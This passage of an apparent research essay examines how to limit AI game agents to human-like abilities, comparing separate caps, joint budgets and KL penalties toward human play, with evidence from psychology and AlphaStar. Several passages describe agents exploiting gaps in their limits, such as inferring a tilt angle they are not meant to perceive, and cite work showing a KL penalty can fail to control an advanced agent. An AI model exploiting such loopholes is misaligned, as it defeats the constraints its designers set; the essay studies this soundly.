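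Google researchers approached the question from the other side, by limiting tool calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-research agents separate caps on the number of searches and the number of pages they could open. To compare agents fairly, they also added up everything each one spent on a question $x$:

$$C(x) = c_{\text{token}}(x) + \sum_{i} c_i(x)\,P_i,$$

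where $c_{\text{token}}$ is the cost of the tokens, $c_i$ is the number of calls to tool $i$ and $P_i$ is the price of one call. The formula measures spending after the fact. It isn't a joint budget, because the agent faces no limit on the total.

The results below are per question and come from Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions. The "tracker" is a message showing the agent how many calls it has left.

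| Cap on each tool | Tracker | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

Judging by the costs, the agent without the tracker did not replace its lost searches with more thinking. Tightening the cap from 100 to 10 reduced its use by about seven calls and its cost by 4.7 cents, so spending on tokens must also have fallen unless an average call costs more than two-thirds of a cent. Liu and colleagues explain that searches and token use tend to rise and fall together because the agent has to read and think about whatever a search returns. This is a weak test of substitution, though, because an agent that doesn't know how many calls it has left can't plan around the limit.

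Under the same cap of 10, the agent with a tracker showing its budget searched 8% more than the agent without one, opened 82% more pages, and cost 31% more in total. It may have been getting more out of each search by reading the results properly, which would be substitution within a single conversation, without any training. But the tracker might also increase reading under a loose cap. Testing this would require an agent with the tracker and a cap of 100. Its tokens would also need to be counted separately, because an agent that replaced two cents' worth of searches with two cents' worth of thinking would have the same total cost.

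## Do people also trade one channel for another?

People rely more on memory when it takes longer to look at the information they need, and they move more slowly when aiming at a small target. Psychologists have measured both trade-offs well enough to show roughly how much people give up in each.

### Looking or remembering

Much of the evidence comes from a block-copying task that Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz made well known in 1995. A person copies a pattern of eight coloured blocks, called the model, by moving blocks one at a time from a supply to a work area. An eye tracker records every look back at the model.

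Pelz (1995), in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, describes a version with real blocks on a board. People can copy up to four blocks from memory with few errors, but with the model in view they looked at it about 1.5 times per block. Most often they looked, picked up a block, looked again and put the block down. They probably got the colour from one look and the position from the other. In an earlier version on a computer, making all the blocks the same colour reduced the looks from 1.6 to 1.0 per block, which supports this explanation.

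Pelz then moved the model so far to the side that people had to turn their head and body to see it. Each look took about 420 ms longer, and the average number of looks per block fell from 1.43 to 1.17.

Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006), in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, varied the cost of looking over a wider range. On their computer screen, a grey box hid the model until the person moved the mouse cursor into it. In one experiment the box then stayed shut for up to 3.2 seconds. The researchers assigned each person at random to one waiting time and left out the first ten patterns, so that people had time to adapt. These are the averages per pattern:

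| Wait | Times the person opened the model | Length of first look | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 1.6 s | 2.00 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 1.7 s | 2.39 |
| 0.4 s | 4.5 | 1.9 s | 2.49 |
| 0.8 s | 3.7 | 2.4 s | 2.94 |
| 1.6 s | 3.5 | 3.6 s | 3.11 |
| 3.2 s | 2.9 | 4.6 s | 3.58 |

This experiment shows substitution in people. Only the wait to look differed between the groups, and the number of blocks placed after one look is a fairly direct measure of memory. The wait discouraged looking without capping it, but a wait of the right length can have the same effect as a limit, just as the right price can for rationed households. Anyone who copies eight blocks in fewer looks must remember more per look, so the task links the two measures. But people could have sat through the waits, so the task didn't force them to look less often.

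People also needed more looking time for each extra block as they remembered more blocks. With a wait of 0.8 seconds instead of none, their first look was 0.79 seconds longer and they then placed 0.94 more blocks, which is about 0.8 seconds of looking per extra block. When the wait increased from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, each extra block took about 3.5 seconds of looking.

People don't always gain by trading one channel for another. Gray and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Gray and Fu asked people to program a simulated video recorder. One group could always see the programme details, such as the channel and start time. A second group had to click on a grey box to see each detail. A third group had the same boxes but had to memorise all the details first. The group that memorised the details made the fewest errors, and the group that had only the boxes made the most, although they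 could check any detail with one click. Recalling a half-learned detail took an estimated 0.5 to 1 second, while uncovering it took 1 to 1.5 seconds, so people seem to have relied on memory because it was faster, even though it was less accurate.

### A learning program with human costs

Gray and colleagues also wrote a reinforcement-learning program for the block task. Before each look, it chose how many blocks to memorise. Every step took about as long as it takes a person (for example, 185 ms to shift attention and 150 ms to click), and the program could forget blocks it had memorised. The researchers trained it solely to finish quickly, using 100,000 patterns at each waiting time.

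The program's best choice was to memorise two blocks on its first look with waits of up to 0.4 seconds, three at 0.8 seconds, five at 1.6 seconds and all eight at 3.2 seconds. Optimisation therefore shifted effort from looking to memory, as expected from the argument about caps. However, the researchers had supplied the eight choices and the time each took, so the result doesn't show that a neural network would discover such strategies unaided.

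The change in behaviour was also much larger than the gain in speed. With a wait of 3.2 seconds, memorising two blocks on the first look instead of eight would have slowed the program by only 1.3 seconds out of about 38.

Gray and colleagues made the program's choices slightly random and fitted four of its settings to the number of blocks people placed. The program then also closely matched how often and how long people looked. They concluded that people choose between remembering and looking only by how long each takes.

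Ballard's group argued that people avoid using memory even when it would save time. Gray and colleagues report that the group found copying a block took 3 seconds with two looks and 1.5 seconds with one. They object that people mostly used single looks near the end of a pattern, after seeing the blocks several times. The objection is fair, but their own model doesn't rule out a preference for saving memory, because they knew of no version of that theory precise enough to test against the model.

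### Newer experiments in virtual reality

Later evidence suggests that people do remember less than would let them finish fastest. In *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory* (Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre, 2021), 24 people copied arrangements of objects in virtual reality. The model arrangement was either in line with the work area or up to 135° to the side. The researchers counted how many features people used between looks at the model, treating an object's identity and position as separate features.

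When the model was in line with the work area, people used only one feature at a time in 60% of cases. At 135°, this fell to less than 30%, and the average rose from about one feature to two. At every angle, people finished faster on arrangements where they used more memory, although the benefit levelled off at two or three features. They might have saved time by remembering more, but some arrangements may have been easier both to remember and to copy.

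People may be trying to save effort as well as time. *Acquisition vs. Memorization Trade-Offs Are Modulated by Walking Distance and Pattern Complexity*, a study in which people had to walk to see the model, distinguishes processing time from energy and mental effort. If remembering is tiring, a person might reasonably accept a slower method.

*Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* (Kumle, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 220 people and found the same shift towards memory when the model was 90° to the side. People who used more memory than others when looking was easy mostly did so when it was hard too, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Thirty participants repeated the task about a week later, and their ranking stayed much the same.

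These differences have little to do with how much a person can remember. In a group of 100 people, tests of memory capacity and attention together explained only about 8% of the variation in memory use. In *Regulating Memory Use*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) moved the model that people were copying further away on a computer screen, which raised the number of items they copied per look from 1.41 to 1.58. The study found no link between that number and a person's memory capacity. A designer who measured only memory capacity would therefore greatly overestimate how much people use.

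The trade also seems to work in the other direction. *Eye Movements as Proxy for Visual Working Memory Usage* reports that people with Korsakoff syndrome, a disorder that impairs memory, rely more on looking. This fits substitution but is weaker evidence than the waiting-time experiment, because the syndrome can affect more than memory.

### Speed or precision

In another experiment, Gray and colleagues put a button over the model and varied the button's width from 260 pixels to 8. With the smallest button, people opened the model 3.5 times per pattern instead of 5.1, and placed 3.13 blocks after the first look instead of 2.22. They remembered more because the model had become harder to open.

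Small targets take longer to hit, and *Fitts's law*, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, gives the relationship:

$$MT = a + b \log_2\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right).$$

$MT$ is the time the movement takes, $D$ is the distance to the centre of the target, and $W$ is the target's width along the line of movement. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits. Experimenters find $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to measured times. The constant $a$ is the part of the time that doesn't depend on difficulty, and $b$ is the extra time per bit. Halving the width or doubling the distance adds one bit.

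Fitts had people tap back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus. According to *Fitts' Law as a Research and Design Tool in Human-Computer Interaction* (MacKenzie, 1992), each tap took 180 ms when the plates were 2 inches wide and 2 inches apart, and 731 ms when they were a quarter of an inch wide and 16 inches apart. The fitted line has an intercept $a$ of 12.8 ms and a slope $b$ of 94.7 ms per bit.

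Published values of $a$ and $b$ for the mouse differ widely. Card, English and Burr (1978), in *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, found $a$ = 1,030 ms and $b$ = 96 ms, using a slightly different logarithm. Epps (1986) found $a$ = 108 ms and $b$ = 392 ms. Doubling the required precision therefore adds about 0.1 seconds by the first set of figures and 0.4 seconds by the second.

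MacKenzie and Soukoreff (2003), in *Card, English, and Burr (1978)*, explain part of the difference. In the 1978 experiment, people began each trial with their hand on the keyboard, so the measured time probably included reaching for the mouse. The modern standard also calculates performance differently, by dividing the difficulty of a movement by the time it takes. It replaces $W$ with a width based on where people's clicks land, so rushing and missing doesn't improve the score. Using this method as far as the old data allowed, MacKenzie and Soukoreff got 2.65 bits per second, or 4.32 after subtracting half a second for grasping the mouse. Studies that follow the standard mostly find 4 to 5 bits per second.

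One derivation of Fitts's law, which MacKenzie traces to Crossman and Goodeve, shows why precision takes time. Suppose a hand approaches its target in several small movements. Each takes a time $t$ and leaves a fraction $p$ of the remaining distance still to cover. After $n$ movements the hand is $p^n D$ from the centre, and it has reached the target once this distance is no more than $W/2$. Solving for $n$ and multiplying by $t$ gives

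$$MT = \frac{t}{\log_2(1/p)}\,\log_2\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right).$$

With $t$ = 290 ms and $p$ = 0.07, each bit takes about 76 ms, which is close to what Fitts measured. The derivation is approximate, because some real movements include just one correction.

A program that sets the cursor's coordinates directly makes no error, so $p$ is zero and the size of the target doesn't affect its speed. Delaying its reactions wouldn't make it trade speed for precision, because it never needs to check where the cursor lands.

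A cap on click rate also leaves this advantage in place. Under AlphaStar's limit of 264 actions a minute, such a program could hit a target 10 pixels wide and 500 pixels away with every click. The modern standard calculates difficulty as $\log_2(D/W + 1)$, which here is 5.7 bits, so the program would achieve about 25 bits per second. At 4 to 5 bits per second, a person would need 1.1 to 1.4 seconds for each click. Professional players are probably faster than the people in these studies, but a fivefold difference is hard to explain by skill alone. (The need to aim may also be one reason why professionals usually act more slowly in combat than outside it.)

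### One pool or several?

These experiments link pairs of channels, but it is less clear whether all human abilities compete for the same resource. *Time-Based Binding as a Solution to and a Limitation for Flexible Cognition* notes that researchers agree that the mind has limited resources but disagree about what kind of limits they are.

Daniel Kahneman argued in *Attention and Effort* (1973) that people have a single limited capacity for mental work, which grows somewhat when they are more alert and which they divide among whatever they are doing. Sharing one capacity explains why very different activities can interfere with each other, as when a driver stops talking to deal with difficult traffic. It also fits the finding that people's pupils widen as they try to hold more digits in mind, as if all mental work drew on the same capacity.

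A single capacity explains less well why some demanding tasks hardly interfere with each other. In 1972, Allport, Antonis and Reynolds reported that skilled pianists could play unfamiliar sheet music while repeating aloud speech they heard, with little loss in either task. In a 1977 experiment by McLeod, people tracked a moving target with one hand while identifying tones. Their tracking suffered more when they answered with the other hand than when they answered by voice.

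Christopher Wickens proposed that people have several separate resources. In his theory, seeing uses a different resource from hearing, words use a different one from spatial information, and perceiving and thinking use a different one from choosing and making a response. Two tasks interfere to the extent that they need the same resources. The pianists read music and played it with their hands, while they listened to speech and repeated it aloud, so the two tasks shared few resources.

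Kahneman had allowed for some of this, since in his theory two tasks can also compete for the same sense or limb. But the more interference such competition explains, the less there is for the general capacity to explain. Wickens's theory, by contrast, is hard to refute unless the list of resources is fixed in advance, because a researcher can propose another separate resource whenever two tasks fail to interfere.

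When two signals come in quick succession, people respond late to the second, even when one is a sound they answer by voice and the other is a picture they answer by hand. Separate resources don't easily explain this delay either. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* describes two explanations. People may be able to choose only one response at a time, or both tasks may slow down because they share a central capacity. The paper also cites evidence that people can to some extent switch between handling tasks one after another and handling them together.

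The findings best fit a combination of a shared central limit and more specific limits on senses and movements. If so, limiting a person's clicks would free some capacity for planning, because choosing each click takes thought, but the freed capacity for moving the hand could not be used for planning. People should therefore substitute more between some channels than others.

### What would look inhuman?

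Since people substitute too, an agent that shifts effort when limited isn't behaving unlike a human. An agent meant to resemble a person should remember more when looking becomes slow and take longer over small targets. The rate at which it trades could still be inhuman. In the waiting-time experiment, people needed roughly 0.8 to 3.5 seconds of extra looking for each additional block. An agent that needed a hundredth of a second would shift in the same direction as a person but pay almost nothing for it. (A joint budget would have to set its exchange rates from human measurements like these.)

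One of an agent's channels might also take no time or effort to use. For example, an agent that could memorise the whole pattern instantly and never forget it would finish fastest by opening the model once, however long the wait. People opened it 5.6 times when there was no wait and 2.9 times when the wait was 3.2 seconds. The agent would show no substitution as looking became slower, so an experimenter who tested only for a shift between channels would miss its superhuman memory. That memory is easiest to see when there is no wait.

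## Can a list of separate caps describe a human?

A list of separate caps can keep every channel of an agent within the human range and still allow combinations that no human can manage. How much this matters depends on what the caps are for.

### The case for separate caps

Separate caps are easy to check. A designer can measure each channel by itself and enforce the limit in the software between the agent and the game, without a theory of how human attention works. If an agent takes 23 actions in five seconds when the cap is 22, the designer can see the violation in the log. The designer can also tighten one cap without recalculating the others.

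Separate caps are also easy to explain and argue about. Musk stated his two conditions in a single post. DeepMind worked out AlphaStar's conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees because, as Vinyals and colleagues write, there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for such matches. TLO then approved the result, finding the agent better than people in some ways and worse in others, but fair overall. He wasn't independent of the project, but any professional could form a similar opinion after a few games.

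Human sport works similarly. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveling the Playing Field* that contests between people have explicit rules about physical differences, such as weight classes and bans on certain drugs, but treat knowledge, calculation and calm under pressure as part of a player's skill. They also describe proposed rules for football between people and robots, which say that a robot shouldn't be able to run much faster than a person and should talk to its teammates only through sounds a person could hear.

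The caps may not need to describe a human. David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, argued in a 2020 master's thesis that fairness matters to researchers mainly as a proxy for working on the right problem. Chess without time limits, for example, becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while a limit of one microsecond turns it into a contest in writing fast code, with almost no room for planning. On this view, a cap on StarCraft actions works if the agent still has to solve the strategic problems that made the game interesting, even if no person would play the way it does.

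Choi's argument works well for a research benchmark but less well for an agent that has to stand in for a human teammate. It also may not reassure a player who loses to an agent with a combination of abilities no human could have.

### Two caps that restrict nothing

Suppose a person can reach 4 on action rate or 4 on planning, but never more than 5 in total, because both use the same attention. A designer tests the two abilities separately and caps the agent at 4 on each. In the earlier example with $U = 12a + 12p - a^2 - p^2 - ap$, the uncapped agent chose $a = p = 4$, where $U = 48$. Neither cap binds, so training under them changes nothing. No person can reach that point, because it requires a total of 8. The best a person can do is 2.5 on each, where $U = 41.25$.

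Tighter caps would fix this, but they would also rule out some things a person can do. An agent can use both caps fully at once, so it stays within human limits only if the caps add up to 5 or less. Caps of 2.5 and 2.5 would lower its performance to 41.25. A person can also act at 4 and plan at 1 during a fight, then do the reverse afterwards. The capped agent could do neither, so it would act too slowly in fights and plan too little between them.

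The *human feasible set* is all the combinations that a person can achieve at the same time. On a graph of action against planning, the caps of 4 and 4 allow a square, and the human feasible set is that square with one corner cut off. Because more of each channel helps, the agent's best option within the caps is in the missing corner.

The mismatch grows quickly with the number of channels. With two channels, a person can reach 72% of the area inside the caps. If a third channel has the same maximum of 4 and draws on the same total of 5, this falls to 32% of the volume. With five such channels, it falls to 2.5%.

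These figures assume that all the channels compete for one resource. If human abilities were completely independent, the square would describe a person correctly and the objection would fail. The psychological evidence suggests that they are partly independent.

In StarCraft, for example, AlphaStar's first limit on bursts of actions was close to the speed that professionals reach when little is happening. Korzekwa found that professionals were much slower in combat, when they also had to think about what they were doing. The limit therefore let AlphaStar make combat decisions while acting at a speed that professionals reached only in quieter moments.

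A designer can make the problem worse by taking each cap from a different person. Caps taken from the fastest clicker, the most accurate aimer and the player with the best memory describe someone who is all three, and there may be no such player.

### Averages, peaks and whole distributions

Even for a single channel, a designer has to decide which human statistic to base the cap on. The Terran players whom AlphaStar met online averaged 174 effective actions per minute (EPM) and reached a maximum of 873. A cap on the average alone would let an agent save its actions for one overwhelming fight, while a cap on the peak alone would let it act at 873 EPM, five times the human average, for the whole game.

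An agent can stay within both caps and still act at a rate that human players almost never reach. It could act at 873 EPM for a fifth of the game, do nothing for the rest, and average 174. Human players exceeded 671 EPM only about a thousandth of the time.

The designer could also require the agent to use each speed about as often as people do. This rules out the agent that sprints for a fifth of the game, but it doesn't limit what the actions achieve. Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, objects that an agent could match the human distribution of APM and still have an advantage, because people waste some of their actions and AlphaStar doesn't. Matching EPM would remove only part of that advantage, because EPM can count a click as effective even if it is poorly aimed.

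A distribution also leaves out timing. A person might spend half the game at 4 on action and 1 on planning, and the other half at 1 and 4, while an agent spends half the game at 4 on both and the other half at 1 on both. On each channel, both spend half their time at 4 and half at 1, so the agent passes. If every moment matters equally, the agent gains nothing, since its performance averages 34.5 and the person's is always 39. But if a few moments decide the game and the agent can recognise them, it will perform at 48 in those moments against the person's 39.

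An inspector could catch this agent only by looking at both channels together, or at how each one changes during the game. The bot detectors described by Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest that order in time carries a lot of information. The early detector used 20 summary figures for each match and scored 0.58 out of 1. A newer network used ten figures per player from each of the last 250 states of the game and scored 0.88 without using the map. However, the newer network also had far more data, with 93,195 game logs compared with 800 training matches, so order in time may not explain the whole improvement.

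### How long would the list have to be?

Adding more caps is the obvious response, and Canaan and colleagues give an idea of how many there might be. They list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a program can be unfair:

- input: what each side perceives
- output: which actions each side can take, and how fast and precisely
- experience: how much each side has practised
- knowledge: what others have worked out for it, such as a book of chess openings
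- computation
- psychology, including fear and fatigue
- common sense, such as knowing that coins are good and dragons are dangerous

When Canaan and colleagues wrote, people had the advantage in common sense, so making a contest fair could also mean helping the program. Some of the other items are hard to quantify. They consider comparing computation by energy use, but nobody can easily separate the energy a player spends on the game from the energy spent staying alive. Attention is just as difficult, because a designer would have to choose a limit for each game and decide which parts of the game the agent should attend to, as Świechowski and Ślęzak note.

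Researchers don't agree on what belongs in the list either. AlphaStar's agents each had up to 200 years of practice, which is unfair if the list includes experience. Madan doesn't object to this, because evolution has also prepared people in ways that are hard to measure, and because the interesting question is how an agent makes decisions after it has finished learning. Madan would rather add limits on attention and aim. In one replay, AlphaStar clicked on an object at the edge of the screen when only a few pixels of it were visible.

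Even when a channel is on the list, capping it at a human level may not make the agent's behaviour human-like. OpenAI Five had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds (ms), which a person can achieve. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noticed that its five characters still interrupted spells and combined their abilities in ways that looked impossible for people. A person who can react to an expected signal in 200 ms can't necessarily do so every time in a ten-player battle while coordinating with four teammates.

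Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, including a human's history of experiences. They don't think imperfect contests are worthless, and few designers need complete fairness. But their conclusion implies that no list of caps is ever complete, so a designer needs a reason other than completeness to stop adding caps.

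### The most detailed list so far

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) took most of their artificial partners' limits from measurements of people. They wanted partners that another AI could practise with before it worked with humans. Their game is a version of Lunar Lander, in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags.

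Each constrained agent trained from scratch under all of these limits:

- A processing delay means that it sees the game as it was about 80 to 110 ms earlier.
- A motor delay of about 60 to 80 ms passes before its chosen action takes effect.
- A refractory period of about 120 to 150 ms follows each new input, and the agent can't start another until it ends.
- Once it presses a key, it has to hold it for at least 80 ms.
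- It doesn't notice small changes in speed or tilt.

The delays vary from moment to moment, with an occasional long one to imitate a lapse of attention. The limits on perception follow *Weber's law*, which holds that the smallest change a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the current value. Each agent receives a random number $p$ between 0 and 1, which sets both of its fractions:

$$w_{\text{tilt}} = 0.045 + 0.035\,p, \qquad w_{\text{speed}} = 0.07 + 0.04\,p.$$

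An agent with $p = 0$ notices a 7% change in speed, while one with $p = 1$ notices only changes of at least 11%. The software compares each new value with the last one the agent noticed, so the agent eventually notices a slow drift. It also sets a minimum threshold for speed, because a threshold that was always a fixed fraction of speed would let the agent notice changes too small for a human to see just before landing, when speed is very low.

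The shared number $p$ links the caps, so an agent that is good at judging speed is also good at judging tilt. But $p$ describes differences between individuals. It doesn't make an agent choose between channels, because watching the tilt closely doesn't worsen its view of the speed. In the two-channel example, a number like $p$ would give one agent caps of 4 and 4 and another caps of 3 and 3, and each could still use both of its caps in full.

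A person feels which key is down, but an agent with delayed sight would have to work this out from the spacecraft's movement. Simmons and colleagues therefore also told each agent, without delay, which side thruster it was firing.

### Did the constrained agents play like people?

The researchers compared 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents with 20 people who were new to the game. They measured 22 features of each player's flights and combined them into a single distance between groups. The distance from the human group was 4.12 for the constrained agents and 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, with 95% of the splits between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits made the agents considerably more human-like, but as a group they were still easy to tell from people.

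The constrained agents were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features. These averages show where the limits worked and where they didn't:

| Feature | People | Constrained agents | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
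| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Speed of descent (game units) | 0.343 | 0.217 | 0.342 |
| Time with no engine firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Length of flight | 5.2 s | 8.0 s | 4.0 s |

Key presses changed most, as expected, since the limits mainly concern them. Other features moved away from the human average. The agents descended at almost exactly the same speed as people without limits in place, but with limits they descended more than a third slower and took twice as long to land.

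The slower descent looks like substitution. The reward penalises fuel use but not time, so an agent with slow reactions can descend gently to give itself longer to respond. The comparison is also better than most, because both groups had been trained and each contained 45 agents. However, it does not include a frozen agent, so longer key presses and late corrections might explain the slower descent without any learning.

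The constrained agents took 131 ms on average to correct a tilt, which is less than their own combined delay of at least 140 ms. They must often have chosen the correction before the spacecraft reached the angle at which the researchers started timing. They could have predicted the tilt, because the limits on perception don't cover the spacecraft's turning rate. As Simmons and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can add up that rate over time to work out an angle it isn't supposed to notice. The correct thruster may also sometimes have been firing already, since the constrained agents had a side thruster on 43% of the time, compared with 30% for people.

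Adding up the turning rate takes memory, and the specification doesn't limit memory. Simmons and colleagues gave all their agents a recurrent network, partly to make up for the information that the constrained agents lack because of the delays. They compare the network to human working memory, but they didn't match its capacity to a person's or measure what it held. Their results can't show whether the constrained agents relied on memory more than the unconstrained ones did.

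Some of the remaining difference may come from practice, which the specification doesn't limit either. The agents had trained for up to 2.5 million steps, while the people played ten games each. Experienced players might well correct a tilt in much less than 286 ms. The length of a main-engine press also varied about three and a half times as much among people as among constrained agents, so the limits describe a narrow range of humans at best.

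Even if a list of caps describes a human incompletely, the constrained agents may still be good enough as training partners. AI agents that practised with them later worked with unfamiliar artificial partners about as well as agents trained by two established methods did. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 people to test whether this also holds for human partners.

### Human play as a restraint

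Vinyals and colleagues credit human games with keeping AlphaStar from exploiting the gaps in its own interface. Besides the initial imitation and the penalty for departing from it, the agent earned rewards in some games for following a strategy that a person had used. DeepMind tested all three in the same simplified setup as the action limits:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
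| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and the strategy rewards | 1,540 |

The penalty for straying from human play made AlphaStar much stronger, adding 380 points. An agent that experiments at random will almost never build flying units and use them well, because this takes thousands of correct steps and a clumsy attempt leaves the agent worse off than not trying. Human games show the agent which strategies are worth learning.

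These ratings don't test the explanation for the unused gaps, because they measure how well the agents played, not what they did with the interface. The agent with no human data couldn't have tested it either, because it was weaker than the game's "very easy" bot, which scored 418, and was probably too weak to exploit anything. A better test would compare the agents rated 1,020 and 1,400, which differ only in the penalty, and count how often each one selected units or chose targets in ways that a person couldn't. The paper doesn't report these counts.

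The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a study of driving agents, uses this form:

$$D = \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the imitator, $\pi$ is the agent, and $o$ is what the agent currently observes. Training adds up this difference over the situations the agent encounters, multiplies the total by a weight $\lambda$, and pushes the agent to keep the result small.

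Unlike separate caps, a penalty like this doesn't require the designer to list the channels. Human games contain no examples of a person acting at 4 and planning at 4 at the same time. If that combination leads to visibly unusual actions, the penalty applies to them, even if nobody thought to link the two channels.

But an agent will accept the penalty if winning is worth more, so much depends on $\lambda$. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained agents to play the cooperative card game Hanabi, using several values of $\lambda$. At 0 and 0.01 the agents drifted far from human play, while at the higher values the divergence fell during training.

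The form of the penalty matters too. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and never choose C. An agent that picks C 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves like a person, has a divergence of only 0.11. An agent that never picks C but picks B only once in 10,000 times has a divergence of 0.60. This version penalises dropping a human habit much more than adding an inhuman one. Reversing the roles of $\tau$ and $\pi$ would make the penalty for choosing C infinite.

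Small departures can also add up. In a game where a player repeatedly chooses between two orders, people might pick the better one half the time. An agent that picks it 60% of the time would have a divergence of just 0.02 per decision, and no single choice would look strange. Over 1,000 decisions, it would pick the better order about 600 times. A person choosing independently each time would do that well less than once in a billion games.

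The penalty also doesn't apply to how the agent reaches its decisions. An agent could remember every unit it has ever seen, or search fifty moves ahead, and incur no penalty as long as it chose the kinds of action that people choose. Human data therefore can't replace a cap on memory or planning if the designer cares about those channels for their own sake.

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) uses a stricter method, building the agent's behaviour out of short pieces of recorded human movement. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) extended this method and tested it with 22 people, who watched pairs of videos and picked the more human-like player. The best agent won 54% of its comparisons, while a real human won 71%. The judges found some of the other agents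 mechanical because they touched objects with too much precision and force, even though these agents had also learned their movements from people.

Human data gives the least guidance in situations people never get into. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a KL penalty can fail to control a sufficiently advanced agent when the imitator is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. In unfamiliar situations, such a predictor can't confidently rule out actions the person would never take, so the agent can take them with little penalty. They write that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the full effect, but found signs of it in a language model. A very fast StarCraft agent could create unfamiliar situations itself, for instance by fighting on six fronts at once. The imitator would have few human examples to go by, but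 a cap on action rate would work as well as ever.

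## What is a joint budget, and how would its exchange rates be set?

A joint budget is one limit on the weighted total use of several channels, so an agent that uses more of one has less left for the others. Unlike separate caps, it can rule out combinations that no person could manage. But the designer has to choose a weight for every channel, and a wrong weight can undo much of the benefit.

### A weighted sum

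In its simplest form, a joint budget is a weighted sum:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \le B.$$

Here $x_i$ is how much the agent uses channel $i$ during some period, $w_i$ is how much of the budget one unit of that channel uses, and $B$ is the budget for the period. The exchange rate between channels 1 and 2 is $w_1/w_2$, the number of extra units of channel 2 the agent can use if it gives up one unit of channel 1. The formula resembles the one Google researchers used to add up the cost of tokens and tool calls, except that it limits the total instead of reporting it afterwards.

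The software between the agent and the game enforces the budget. It deducts the amount assigned to each look, click or call to a planning program, and refuses any that would exceed what is left. The designer first has to decide which actions count against the budget. In their lander game, Simmons and colleagues start a recovery period when a key is pressed but not when it is released, because they judge that stopping an action takes less thought than starting one.

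The budget should cover only a few seconds at a time, and any unused part should expire. Otherwise the agent could save its budget for one decisive fight, which people can't do with their attention. A cap on action rate needs a short period for the same reason.

In the two-channel example, performance is $U = 12a + 12p - a^2 - p^2 - ap$, and a person could manage a total of 5 across action and planning. Under the joint budget $a + p \le 5$, the agent chooses 2.5 of each, and its performance is 41.25, the best a person can do. If the designer instead caps action at 2.5 and leaves planning uncapped, the agent chooses 4.75 of planning, and its performance is about 46.3. Its total is then 7.25, well above the person's limit of 5.

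The budget's shadow price is $12 - 2 \cdot 2.5 - 2.5 = 4.5$ points of performance per unit. As with a single cap, a penalty of that size on each unit of either channel would lead the agent to the same choice as the budget does.

### What a wrong price does

Suppose the designer underestimates planning and charges half its true cost, so the budget becomes $a + 0.5p \le 5$. At the agent's best choice, the last bit of budget has to bring the same gain in either channel:

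$$12 - 2a - p = \frac{12 - 2p - a}{0.5}.$$

Together with the budget, this gives $a = 3$ and $p = 4$. The table compares this choice with the others, counting the total at the true human cost:

| Limit | Action | Planning | True total | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 48 |
| $a \le 2.5$ | 2.5 | 4.75 | 7.25 | 46.3 |
| $a + p \le 5$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 41.25 |
| $a + 0.5p \le 5$ | 3 | 4 | 7 | 47 |
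| $a + 2p \le 5$ | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 35.75 |

The agent whose joint budget counts planning at half the correct rate performs better than the agent with only a cap on action. It uses more planning and more action than it would under the correct budget, because undercounting planning leaves more of the budget for action.

If the budget counts planning at half its true exchange rate, tightening the budget doesn't reduce planning at all. The agent keeps planning at 4 and reduces only action, so the joint budget works like a limit on action alone. At rates below half, tightening the budget makes the agent plan more. If planning counts at a quarter of its true rate, for example, cutting the budget from 5 to 4 raises planning from 4 to about 4.3, which is substitution in the strict sense.

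If each unit of planning instead uses up twice as much of the budget as it should, the agent stays within the human total but hardly plans, and it performs well below what a person could achieve. A designer who is unsure of an exchange rate and mainly wants to prevent inhuman combinations should therefore guess high.

### A shared clock

A clock can do the pricing if everything the agent does takes time:

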